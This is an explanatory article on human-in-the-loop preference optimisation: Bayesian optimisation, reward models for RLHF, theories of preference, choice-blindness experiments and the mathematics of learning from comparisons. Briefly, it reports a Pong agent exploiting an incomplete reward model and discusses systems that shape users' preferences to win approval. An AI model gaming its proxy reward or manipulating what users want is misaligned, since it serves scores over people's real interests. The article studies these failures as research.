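# Human-in-the-Loop Optimisation and Drift from What Users Want

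## What is human-in-the-loop optimisation, and what does it mean for it to drift?

Human-in-the-loop optimisation is a way of tuning a computer system to a person's judgment. The system shows the person some outputs, the person judges them, and an algorithm uses those judgments to choose what to show next. Researchers have applied it to photo editing, hearing aids, lighting for computer graphics and the sheen of simulated materials. A large-scale version helps train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

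The method suits people who know what they like when they see it but could not write it down as a formula. Its weakness is that the algorithm has access only to the person's judgments and a score it calculates from them, not to what the person wants. The loop has drifted if the score keeps climbing while the person gets no closer to what they want, or gets further away.

### One round of the loop

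Consider a program that summarises news articles. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, built one around BART, a freely available language model, for a study they had written up in 2022. Their loop leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only four settings:

- The summarisation ratio puts a hard limit on the length of the summary.
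- The length penalty is a softer push towards shorter text.
- Top-p controls how many candidate words the model may draw from at each step. The model keeps the likeliest words until their probabilities add up to p, and ignores the rest.
- Temperature controls how strongly the model favours the likeliest of those candidates. At low temperatures the wording is predictable, and at high ones it wanders.

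Readers can say whether they like a summary, even though few could say whether they want a top-p of 0.6 or 0.8. So an algorithm, called the optimiser, chooses the numbers, and the reader judges the resulting summaries.

In each round, the optimiser picks values for the four settings and the model uses them to write one or more summaries. Depending on the interface, the reader then rates a summary on a slider, chooses between two or ranks several. The reader can also tick "I don't know", which records an incomplete preference (no settled judgment). This differs from indifference, where the reader judges two summaries equally good.

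Next the optimiser updates its learned utility, also called latent utility, which estimates how much the reader would like the summary produced by any combination of settings, including untried ones. The optimiser can use ratings fairly directly, but it needs a statistical model to infer scores that would explain choices and rankings. Finally, it uses the estimate to pick the next settings. Ou and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where trials must be kept few, as they must when each one takes up a person's attention. The method balances trying settings the reader will probably like against trying settings it has little information about.

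The optimiser starts without any feedback, so for the first four rounds it tries settings spread evenly across the range. From the fifth round, it uses the reader's feedback to choose settings, and the reader can end the search at any time by declaring the result satisfactory. Otherwise, the task ends after 20 rounds. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023) uses the same basic procedure for enhancing photographs and simplifying 3D models, with a different set of five settings for each task.

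### Four quantities

Suppose that in round nine the reader rates a 60-word summary 70 out of 100. The optimiser's estimate for those settings is 64, because it also takes account of lower ratings for similar summaries. This example involves four separate quantities: the summary's length, the reader's rating, the optimiser's estimate, and whether the reader got the summary they wanted. Much confusion about these systems comes from mistaking one for another.

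The rating is feedback, which the person supplies. It is noisy, since the same reader might give the same text 60 points tomorrow. The estimate of 64 is the learned utility, the only one of the four that the optimiser tries to raise. The word count is a measured property of the output, which anyone can compute without asking the reader. ROUGE and BLEU, two standard scores for summaries, are also measured properties. They count the words that a summary shares with one by a human writer.

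The fourth quantity is the true preference, what the reader actually wants, which no instrument measures. Ou treats a preference as a private state of mind and a choice as the visible act that follows from it, and notes that outside influences can make the choice a poor guide to the preference. Philosophers and economists disagree about what a true preference is, but the everyday sense is enough to see the problem. Any measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the true preference, including the learned utility, is a proxy.

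The summarising study shows that these quantities can move independently. Ou and colleagues asked participants to shorten the text as much as possible while preserving the article's meaning. Over the rounds, the participants' ratings rose and the summaries got shorter, but BLEU and two of the three ROUGE scores did not detectably change. The paper gives incompatible results for the learned utility, with a significant rise in a table and a non-significant fall in the text.

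Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the computed scores are not true measurements of quality, but they counted a consistent improvement in any one measured property as a sign of successful optimisation. This test is lenient because a falling word count would pass it, even if the summaries got shorter by leaving out the main point.

### Drift

Drift is a growing gap between the learned utility and the true preference. Suppose a reader is tuning the summariser on an article about a drug trial. The early summaries are long and padded, so the reader keeps preferring the shorter ones. The learned utility comes to favour brevity, and the optimiser keeps lowering the summarisation ratio. Eventually the summary loses the sentence explaining that the drug helped only patients under fifty. The reader, who skimmed the article twenty minutes ago, doesn't notice the omission and rates the summary highly.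 Feedback and the learned utility have both gone up, but the summary is now misleading.

Some gaps between the learned utility and what the user wants are harmless. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, a 2007 paper on designing simulated materials, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh argued that accurately modelling someone's taste across all possible outputs would take far too many questions, and that the optimiser needs an accurate model only near the best outputs. If the learned utility is badly wrong about 500-word summaries that the optimiser will never propose, the error does no harm. The dangerous errors are those that give bad outputs high scores, because the optimiser searches for high-scoring outputs.

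The gap can also open because the reader's preference changes. The reader may start out wanting brevity and decide halfway through that they would rather have the figures. Ou and colleagues point out that optimisers that learn from choices generally assume one fixed preference. The reader's earlier choices therefore keep steering the search towards something they no longer want.

Brochu and colleagues use "drift" more narrowly, to mean a person's rating scale shifting over time, so that 70 points in round two and 70 points in round fifteen mean different things. This shift can contribute to drift in the wider sense, which also has other causes.

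### Three meanings of "converged"

People who build these loops often report convergence, which can mean at least three things. The optimiser's proposals may barely change from one round to the next, the user's ratings may rise, or the user may accept the result and stop.

One of these often happens without the others. An optimiser can settle on summaries that the reader finds mediocre. Ratings can rise from awful to tolerable and still be rising when the session reaches its 20-round limit. A reader can also say they are satisfied in round six, when the search has barely begun, because the summary is good enough and they have other things to do, which psychologists call satisficing. Ou criticises an implicit belief in earlier work that the process "would always converge and end in a desired solution", which treats at least two of these meanings as the same.

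Convergence does not rule out drift, either. The loop in the drug-trial example could converge in all three senses.

### Where the method came from

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than its use in optimisation. Ou quotes a study from the 1980s in which a hidden operator rewrote any reasonable command that the computer had failed to understand. That operator made up for the computer's limitations, whereas in human-in-the-loop optimisation the machine adapts to the person.

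The first loops of this kind came from evolutionary computation, in which a formula scores candidate solutions, the best survive, and random changes to the survivors produce the next generation. A person replaces the formula in interactive evolutionary computation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys about 250 papers and dates the field from the biologist Richard Dawkins's work in 1986. Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures, called "biomorphs", and let the user select which of them survived and reproduced. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes that program and uses the same method to evolve plant structures, textures and animations.

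Such programs bred each new generation from whatever the user picked, but they didn't learn a utility function to model the user's taste. They therefore needed many judgments from users, who got tired of giving them. Takagi put the practical limit at about 10 or 20 generations.

Slow computers were another obstacle, because users won't sit through many generations of images when each one takes minutes to render. *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) therefore did the computing in advance. For one scene, the program generated 5,000 random lights, selected 584 that made the scene look as different as possible, and spent about five hours rendering the results. The user then browsed the gallery and picked from it. Ou counts *Design Galleries* as an ancestor of today's systems, though it had no loop, because the user's picks did not affect what the program generated.

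Work such as that of Brochu and colleagues brought learned utility to graphics tools. Their program showed two images of a material, recorded which one the user preferred, updated its estimate of the user's taste and used that estimate to choose the next pair. In a test, five people had to find a target image among 38 materials by clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. One of the two was always the image with the highest learned utility so far, and the experiment compared ways of choosing the other. People needed 8.56 clicks on average when the program chose the image with the largest expected improvement over the current best, and about 18 when it chose the image whose appeal was most uncertain or one from a random spread.

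This is good evidence that searching for improvements on the current best takes less effort than exploring the user's taste in general. It is weaker evidence that people get what they want, because the experimenters assigned each person a target. Brochu and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic as a test of the tool in use.

### The same loop around a whole model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied human-in-the-loop optimisation to an entire neural network, a much larger search than one over four settings. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the rule that sets the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one, and having a person score every move would take hundreds or thousands of hours.

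Their solution was a reward model, a second neural network that learns to score the agent's behaviour in the person's place. The agent acts, for instance by playing a video game, while a person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or reports being unable to compare them. At the same time, the reward model is trained to give the higher score to the clip the person picked, and it usually does. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. The agent trains on the reward model's scores, and the person then judges clips of its new behaviour.

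In the terms used for the summariser, the reward model holds the learned utility. The loop is the same, but it adjusts the agent's whole behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from only 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The same paper contains a case of drift. In one set of runs, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Human error wasn't the cause, because a program supplied the comparisons and always favoured the clip with the higher game score. But as training went on, the agent's play became less like the play in the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of what earned points. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue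 throughout training.

Chatbot developers apply the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to text. Annotators compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to write replies that the model scores highly. In the summariser study, the reader who judged the summaries as they were produced was also the person they had to satisfy. A chatbot in training, by contrast, produces huge numbers of replies that only the reward model scores, and the annotators are mostly not the people who will use the product. So a chatbot's learned utility can match its annotators' judgments closely and still differ from what a given user wants.

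## What counts as what a user actually wants?

A news app offers a reader several summaries of each article. The reader has asked for short ones in the settings, but mostly opens the long ones and most enjoys the dramatic ones. A few weeks later, after telling friends that a new drug cures a disease it only slows, the reader wishes they had been reading the accurate ones.

All four kinds of summary have some claim to be what this reader wants. The reader says they want short summaries when asked (a stated preference), habitually opens long ones (a revealed preference, inferred from behaviour), enjoys reading dramatic ones (an experienced preference), and would endorse accurate ones on consideration (a reflective preference).

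Each of these is open to doubt. The reader may have asked for short summaries without knowing how much a short summary leaves out. They may open the long ones because those appear at the top of the screen, or on an impulse they wouldn't endorse, as some models of browsing assume. They can enjoy a dramatic summary that misinforms them. Even their wish for accuracy arose from an embarrassing dinner and may fade within days.

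The mathematics of learned utility doesn't determine which of the four to serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a "preference" in the technical sense is just an ordering of two options. Researchers can interpret that ordering as a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgment that it is better, all things considered. The same algorithm will run on any of these, so the designer in effect picks one by deciding whether to log taps, ask "Which do you like?" or ask "Which would you want to have read?"

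### Can a single score represent someone's judgments?

A learned utility is supposed to score options so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. This can work only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

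People can break transitivity without being careless. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, describe how this happens when a second criterion enters partway through. Take three summaries of the drug-trial article:

- A has 40 words and doesn't mention any limit on who benefited.
- B has 60 words and says that "some patients" benefited.
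- C has 80 words and says that only patients under fifty did.

The reader wants brevity and sees little difference in content between neighbouring summaries on this list, so they pick A over B and B over C. But when A and C appear side by side, A's missing age limit is obvious, and they pick C. A utility for these choices would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because it makes u(A) greater than itself. The optimiser has to treat at least one choice as a mistake. If it gives all three equal weight, it will score the summaries equally, as if the reader were indifferent, even though they had a reason for every choice.

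One way to remove the cycle is to describe the options more finely, so that "A next to B" and "A next to C" count as different options. But this makes a learned utility much less useful, because a score for one pairing no longer predicts the score for another. Another way is to have the reader rank all three summaries together, since a ranking can't contain a cycle. Ou and colleagues favour this approach but warn that longer lists are more work and may produce worse judgments.

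Completeness fails when a person has no settled judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between living in a democratic country at the risk of severe poverty and living securely in a country without political freedom. Some people can't say which is better, but don't think the two are equally good.

Numerical scores can't represent a reader who is torn between two options, since either one score is larger or the two are equal, and equal scores represent indifference. Suppose the reader can't decide between an accurate, dull summary and a loose, lively one, and the optimiser scores both at 60. An editor then fixes a clumsy phrase in the dull summary, which raises its score to 61. The scores now imply that the reader prefers the dull summary. A reader who had been indifferent would now prefer it, but one who was torn between accuracy and liveliness is probably still torn.

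This is why the summariser's "I don't know" box is useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest richer representations, such as a separate number for each value or a range instead of a point. These can leave some pairs of outputs unranked, so an optimiser may have no single best output to search for.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far we have assumed that the reader already had judgments, even if awkward ones, before anyone asked for them. Psychologists have long argued that people often form their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They call these constructed preferences.

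The classic evidence comes from a 1971 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat such reversals as a warning about the human feedback used to train chatbots. If these reversals also occur with summaries, a reader might choose summary A over summary B in a direct comparison but give B more points on a slider. Two optimisers serving that reader, one using comparisons and the other using sliders, would then move in opposite directions.

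The price people will pay can depend on something even less relevant, such as their social security number. In their 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest two-digit numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The students had little idea what the products were worth to them in dollars, but more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

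The students may have known too little about the products, even though they were familiar. So Ariely and colleagues tested an unpleasant noise, which people could sample before naming the payment they would need to hear it again. They first asked some of their 132 participants whether they would listen for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50. The first group then demanded about 40 cents on average and the second about 60. The gap didn't close over nine trials, even though everyone had plenty of chances to learn how bad the noise was. Both groups sensibly asked for more money when the noise lasted longer.

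That last result is the "coherent" part of the title, and it's a problem for anyone who learns utilities from feedback, because an optimiser would receive orderly answers whether people had a settled taste or were just staying consistent with an arbitrary first answer. In a further experiment, 44 people saw three starting prices in turn, each with a different noise, and the first price influenced their final demand more than the third did. A rating in the first round of a loop might similarly influence ratings in later rounds.

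Later research still finds the effect, but a smaller one. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between the starting number and people's valuations. For openly random numbers it was about 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the social security experiment. Researchers have also disputed whether the effect replicates. In *A Misdiagnosed Failure-to-Replicate*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that one supposed failure was entirely consistent with the original results.

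The arbitrariness also has limits. In an experiment with 90 students, social security numbers again shifted the payment people demanded for the noise, but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus. This suggests that people's comparisons can be steadier than the numbers they give. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reported cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

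### People who defend choices they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people know what they have just chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

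In one experiment, people chose between two faces, and researchers sometimes then showed them the rejected face as if it were the one they had chosen. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps reported afterwards were included. They noticed somewhat more with unlimited viewing time, but the similarity of the two faces made no overall difference. People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

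Choice blindness, the failure to notice that a choice has been swapped for the rejected option, isn't confined to faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. They then used double-ended jars to secretly give shoppers a second taste or smell of the one they had turned down. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, even counting remarks such as that the jam tasted sweeter the second time. They caught no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

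In the closest case to a feedback loop, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot replies and then explain their choice. On the explanation page, Wu sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

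These people may still have had preferences. They may have had a good reason for the first choice, forgotten it, and trusted the experimenter. Wu's participants couldn't see the two replies side by side when they explained themselves, and some of their explanations fitted the reply they had originally picked, even though they never reported a swap. But the experiments do undermine the idea that a fluent explanation confirms a preference. There is also evidence that people can come to prefer the option that was swapped in. Wu cites earlier work in which manipulated choices of faces influenced people's later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

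### Hausman's defence of preference

If choices are this unreliable, one response is to stop talking about hidden preferences and describe only what people choose. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes the opposite view, defining a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a person's own ranking of the options based on everything they consider relevant. Choices are evidence of that ranking, but they also depend on what the person believes and which options are open to them.

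Two readers might both open the long summary, one because they prefer it and the other because they wrongly think the short one, which they prefer, has failed to load. No number of identical taps will reveal that their preferences are opposite without information about what they believe. A defender of revealed preference can answer that the second reader was choosing only from the options they thought were available. That may be right, but it brings a mental state back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. People also have preferences about things they don't get to choose, such as who wins an election.

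Ou and colleagues adopt Hausman's account of preferences as mental rankings for human-in-the-loop optimisation, but note that someone facing a set of options may have no preference among them. The account fits the experiments better than it might seem to, because a ranking doesn't have to be stable, well informed or formed before the question was asked. A reader who makes up their mind while comparing two summaries has a preference by the end. But an optimiser also needs that preference to last, because it uses an answer from round three to choose what to show in round fifteen.

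Erik Angner objects, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), that economics needs no explicit definition of preference and that Hausman has supplied a useful model instead. This position is reasonable for an economist who wants to predict purchases, but it works less well for someone designing an optimisation loop, who has to decide what would count as the loop going wrong.

Hausman's account doesn't settle that either. The reader's total evaluation may favour the long summary at the moment of tapping and the accurate one a month later, and both are real preferences.

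### Should anyone overrule the user?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with treating preferences as basic. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by particular standards, such as accuracy or humour, then weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and only then decides. A utility function learned from those decisions captures what the person chose but not why. For example, two readers may both pick the accurate summary of a drug trial, one because they always want accuracy and the other because their mother takes the drug. The first will also want accuracy in a football report, but the second may prefer humour.

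They therefore limit the use of learned rewards to narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Adjusting the colours of a photograph seems to qualify. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead be aligned with the standards that go with being a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

Designing for what users would prefer after ideal reflection risks paternalism. Someone who asks for short summaries and gets long, careful ones has been overruled, however good the intentions. Users know things about their own lives that designers don't, and adults are entitled to make poor choices about their own reading. Nobody can observe those ideal preferences, so a designer who claims to serve them may follow their own taste instead.

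The objection is strongest when users understand what they asked for and bear the consequences themselves. It is weaker when they can't see the defect, as with the reader who never learns that the drug failed in older patients. It also applies to systems that look deferential. An app that keeps supplying long summaries because the reader taps them is overriding an explicit request, as is one that insists on accuracy.

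Role standards needn't conflict with requests. A good human assistant who is told to keep an answer about a drug to 40 words will do so, and might mention separately that the drug worked only in patients under fifty. The hard case is a user who asks never to be given such caveats. If the agreed standard requires them, then under the proposal of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whoever negotiated the standard decides, and some users will reasonably resent that.

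### What drift can mean without a fixed preference

If people make up some of their preferences as they go, then for some judgments the learned utility has nothing to drift from. For example, a reader who has no view on two nearly identical summaries, and nothing at stake in the answer, can't be led away from what they want.

Other judgments are firmer, and Ghafouri and colleagues list ways to recognise them. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. Many preferences will meet these criteria only partly. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is still worth learning from if the variation reflects real considerations. Sorting feedback this way can change the answer an optimiser would get. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent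 annotators from data on whether AI outputs were harmful, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The idea of drift also makes sense when the user has set an aim that someone can check. The aim in Ou's summary study was to keep an article's meaning, so a summary that drops the age limit fails, however highly the reader rates it. When there is no explicit aim, researchers can often show the user what they missed and see if they change their mind. If a reader withdraws a high rating after learning about the omitted sentence, the rating was a poor guide to what they wanted, even if they had never thought about age limits before.

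Drift is difficult to identify when the loop changes users until they like what it produces, because every rating could then be sincere, stable and in perfect agreement with the learned utility. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. Calling this drift therefore requires looking at how the preference came about, including whether the user knew of the influence and would have accepted it.

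## How does an optimiser learn a utility from ratings and choices?

The summariser's optimiser receives only slider positions, clicks and rankings. Learning a utility from these inputs and choosing the next summary to show both depend on assumptions about how people answer.

### What each kind of feedback carries

A rating is the easiest answer to use because it is already a number. Ratings from different rounds can also rank summaries that the reader never saw together, provided that 70 points meant the same thing in both rounds.

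A choice between two summaries avoids that condition but carries less information. It shows which summary was preferred but not by how much. Ranking four summaries settles six such comparisons and identifies one of 24 possible orders. Picking a favourite from the same four settles only three comparisons, because the order of the rest remains unknown.

Ou and colleagues also tested a hybrid, ranking with distances. Users drag summaries onto a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" and can leave gaps between them, so the answer contains an order and the rough size of each difference. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) provides some earlier support for collecting sizes. It found that comparisons answered with a degree of preference led to faster learning than choices alone, even in unfavourable conditions.

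An interface can also collect answers that the optimiser cannot use. Of nine optimisers that Ou and colleagues list, one models ties and none models incomplete preferences. For the choice and ranking interfaces in their own study, they used an optimiser that models neither, so they discarded both kinds of answer. If a reader couldn't decide between two summaries and ticked "I don't know", that answer had no effect on the learned utility.

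### From ratings to a utility

The usual model of the unknown utility is a Gaussian process. It treats the utilities of any set of outputs as a draw from a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each output and a covariance for each pair. A formula called the kernel sets each covariance, which shrinks as the settings behind the two outputs get further apart. The model therefore assumes that similar settings produce summaries the reader likes about equally.

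Suppose that before any feedback every summary has an expected utility of 50 on the slider, with a standard deviation of 20, and that ratings have a noise of 10. The reader gives one summary 70. Its estimate rises to

50 + 400/(400 + 100) × (70 − 50) = 66,

where 400 and 100 are the squares of 20 and 10. Its standard deviation falls to about 9. Another summary, whose utility has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, moves half as far, to 58, and its standard deviation falls only to 18. A very different summary stays near 50. With more ratings the optimiser does the same calculation using matrices.

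Every prediction therefore comes with an uncertainty, which the optimiser needs when it picks the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware this way, and only one used a different kind of model.

Treating star ratings as noisy measurements of utility is questionable, since the step from four stars to five may be larger than the step from one to two. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, instead treat ratings as ordered categories separated by thresholds on the underlying utility.

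### From choices to a utility

A choice supplies no number to put into that calculation, so the optimiser needs a formula for how likely each choice is, given the utilities. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, supplied the one that many later systems use. They assume that random noise with standard deviation σ blurs each utility at the moment of comparison, and that the person picks whichever option then comes out higher. This gives the probit model:

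P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal utility, the user has a 50% chance of choosing either. A utility gap of √2 σ raises the chance of choosing the higher-utility option to 84%, and a gap twice as large raises it to 98%.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve in place of Φ:

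P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Under the logistic model, a user picks the option with higher utility 73% of the time when the utility gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. After rescaling, the logistic and probit curves look almost the same. The logistic curve approaches certainty more slowly, so a mistaken click on a much worse option distorts the learned utility less.

Both models assume that people answer more reliably as the gap in utility between two options widens. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also become unreliable when two options are so different that they lack a common basis for comparison. In their model, the noise grows with each option's distance from the person's ideal, so even a choice between the ideal and an option far from it never becomes certain. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences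 with Gaussian Processes* drops the requirement that one utility ranks everything, which lets its model represent cycles like the one with the three drug-trial summaries.

Given a choice model, Bayes' theorem combines it with the Gaussian process:

p(u | choices) ∝ p(u) × P(choice 1 | u) × P(choice 2 | u) × …

The first factor, the prior, favours utilities that are moderate in size and similar for similar outputs. Each later factor favours utilities that make an observed choice likely. The result, called the posterior, is no longer a normal distribution. Chu and Ghahramani therefore find its peak, which means minimising

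−Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u,

where zₖ is the winner's utility minus the loser's in choice k, divided by √2 σ, and K is the matrix of prior covariances. They then fit a normal distribution around the peak, a step known as the Laplace approximation. The function they minimise is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

### Choosing the next query

For ratings, a common rule is expected improvement, which Stenger and colleagues trace to work by Močkus in 1974. It scores each candidate x by the average amount by which it would beat the best output so far, counting any shortfall as zero:

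EI(x) = E[ max(u(x) − u(best), 0) ]

Suppose the best summary has an estimated utility of 70. A near-copy of it has an estimate of 68 with a standard deviation of 2, and an unusual summary has an estimate of 60 with a standard deviation of 15. The expected improvement is 0.2 points for the near-copy and 2.3 for the unusual one, so the optimiser tries the unusual one despite its lower estimate.

Comparisons need a different rule because the optimiser has to pick a pair and never measures either option directly. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that uncertainty stays high even at options the user has already judged.

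Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, start from what the optimiser would do if it had to stop now: hand over the option with the highest expected utility. A query is worth as much as its answer would, on average, raise that figure. This value is slow to compute for every possible pair, so they replace it with the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

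EUBO(A, B) = E[ max(u(A), u(B)) ]

If the posterior is normal with means m(A) and m(B), the expected value of the larger of u(A) and u(B) is m(B) + dΦ(d/s) + sφ(d/s), where d is m(A) − m(B), s is the standard deviation of u(A) − u(B), and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A pair scores well if its options look good and it is unclear which is better.

Lin and colleagues proved that when people answer without noise, the pair with the highest EUBO is also the most valuable query. With noise, that pair's value is at most about 0.43σ below the best noise-free value. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) have since found an exact formula for a query value of the kind EUBO was designed to avoid computing. Choosing queries with this formula often outperformed existing rules on benchmark problems, though they also describe a case where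 it does poorly.

### Two choices, worked through

The three drug-trial summaries from earlier have 40 words (A), 60 words (B) and 80 words (C). Each summary's utility has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring lengths and 0.06 between A and C. With √2 σ set to 1, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(u(A) − u(B)).

| | Before any choice | After A beats C | After B beats A |
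|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Utility of B | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Utility of C | 0 | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| EUBO of A and B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| EUBO of A and C | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| EUBO of B and C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

At the start, the three utility estimates are equal, so EUBO depends only on how uncertain the difference between each pair is. A and C are the least alike, so their difference is the most uncertain and they form the first query. When the reader picks A, its estimated utility rises, C's falls by the same amount, and B's stays the same because B is equally similar to both.

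The pair A and B now has the highest EUBO. The model gives A a 61% chance of winning, but the reader picks B. B's utility rises and A's falls. C's utility also rises, from −0.37 to −0.22, because C resembles B, even though the reader hasn't looked at C again. A won earlier, so the model gives B only a 55% chance of winning a rematch.

That rematch is the next query, since A and B are still the pair with the highest EUBO. The reader has now judged A twice, but A's standard deviation has fallen only from 1 to 0.86. One rating with the same noise would have reduced it to 0.58. Lin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here either, because it allows a shortfall of up to 0.30 and the rematch would be worth only 0.21 even without noise.

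### Why learned utilities can't simply be compared

Adding 10 to all three utilities in the table would leave every predicted choice unchanged, because the formula uses only their differences. Doubling every utility and σ would also leave the predictions unchanged. Choices therefore determine only the differences between utilities relative to the assumed noise. The prior partly determines the particular numbers in the table by centring them on zero and giving them a typical size.

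This makes a learned utility hard to interpret even within one session. In the example, the highest utility fell from 0.37 to 0.35 after the second choice, although the optimiser had gained information and the reader's taste hadn't changed. Ou and colleagues compared learned utilities across rounds to see whether the optimiser was approaching what the user expected. But those utilities can rise or fall because the fit has changed, even when the summaries are no better or worse.

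The problem is worse when comparing users. Suppose Ana picks short summaries over long ones 98% of the time, and Ben picks long over short 84% of the time. If we assume the same noise for both, Ana's utility gap is twice Ben's. She may care twice as much, or she may care as much as he does and read more attentively. We can't tell which from their choices. A designer who adds the two utilities to find a compromise will give both users short summaries, perhaps only because Ana read more attentively.

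A similar gap can occur within one person's data. If a reader compares A with B and later C with D, no answer connects the two pairs. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive KappaSharp* that comparisons leave one free shift in utility for each group of options that no chain of comparisons links to the rest. When settings can take any value, EUBO almost always proposes two new options, so each round can add another isolated pair. The comparisons then determine at most about half of the quantities the optimiser has to estimate, and it relies on the prior's assumptions about similarity for the rest.

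Ou and colleagues state that EUBO always includes the current best option in each comparison, which would link the pairs, but its definition doesn't require this. An interface can link them by carrying one option over from each round to the next, though this means trying fewer new ones. Shao and colleagues strengthen the prior where it is weakest, without changing the queries. This improved results by up to 10.9% on 11 benchmark problems, though they acknowledge that it adds no real information about the user.

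### What the convergence proofs cover

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved the first bound on total regret for learning from comparisons over a continuous range of options. Total regret is the difference in utility between the best available option and the one shown, summed over all rounds. Their algorithm compares each new option with the previous one. It picks the new option that could beat the previous one by the most under any utility still reasonably consistent with the answers so far.

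The proof assumes that the user has one fixed utility, that a known kernel describes its smoothness, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these conditions, average regret shrinks towards zero with high probability as queries accumulate. For a common smooth kernel, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of queries, so halving it can take about 16 times as many queries.

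Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) improved the rate in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*. They proved a bound under which halving the regret takes about four times as many queries for the same kind of kernel, again ignoring slower-growing terms. Some earlier bounds contained a factor that can exceed 22,000 when utilities run from −5 to 5, because comparisons with an obvious winner reveal little. Their algorithm removes this factor by working in rounds and discarding options unlikely to be the best, so the remaining comparisons are closer.

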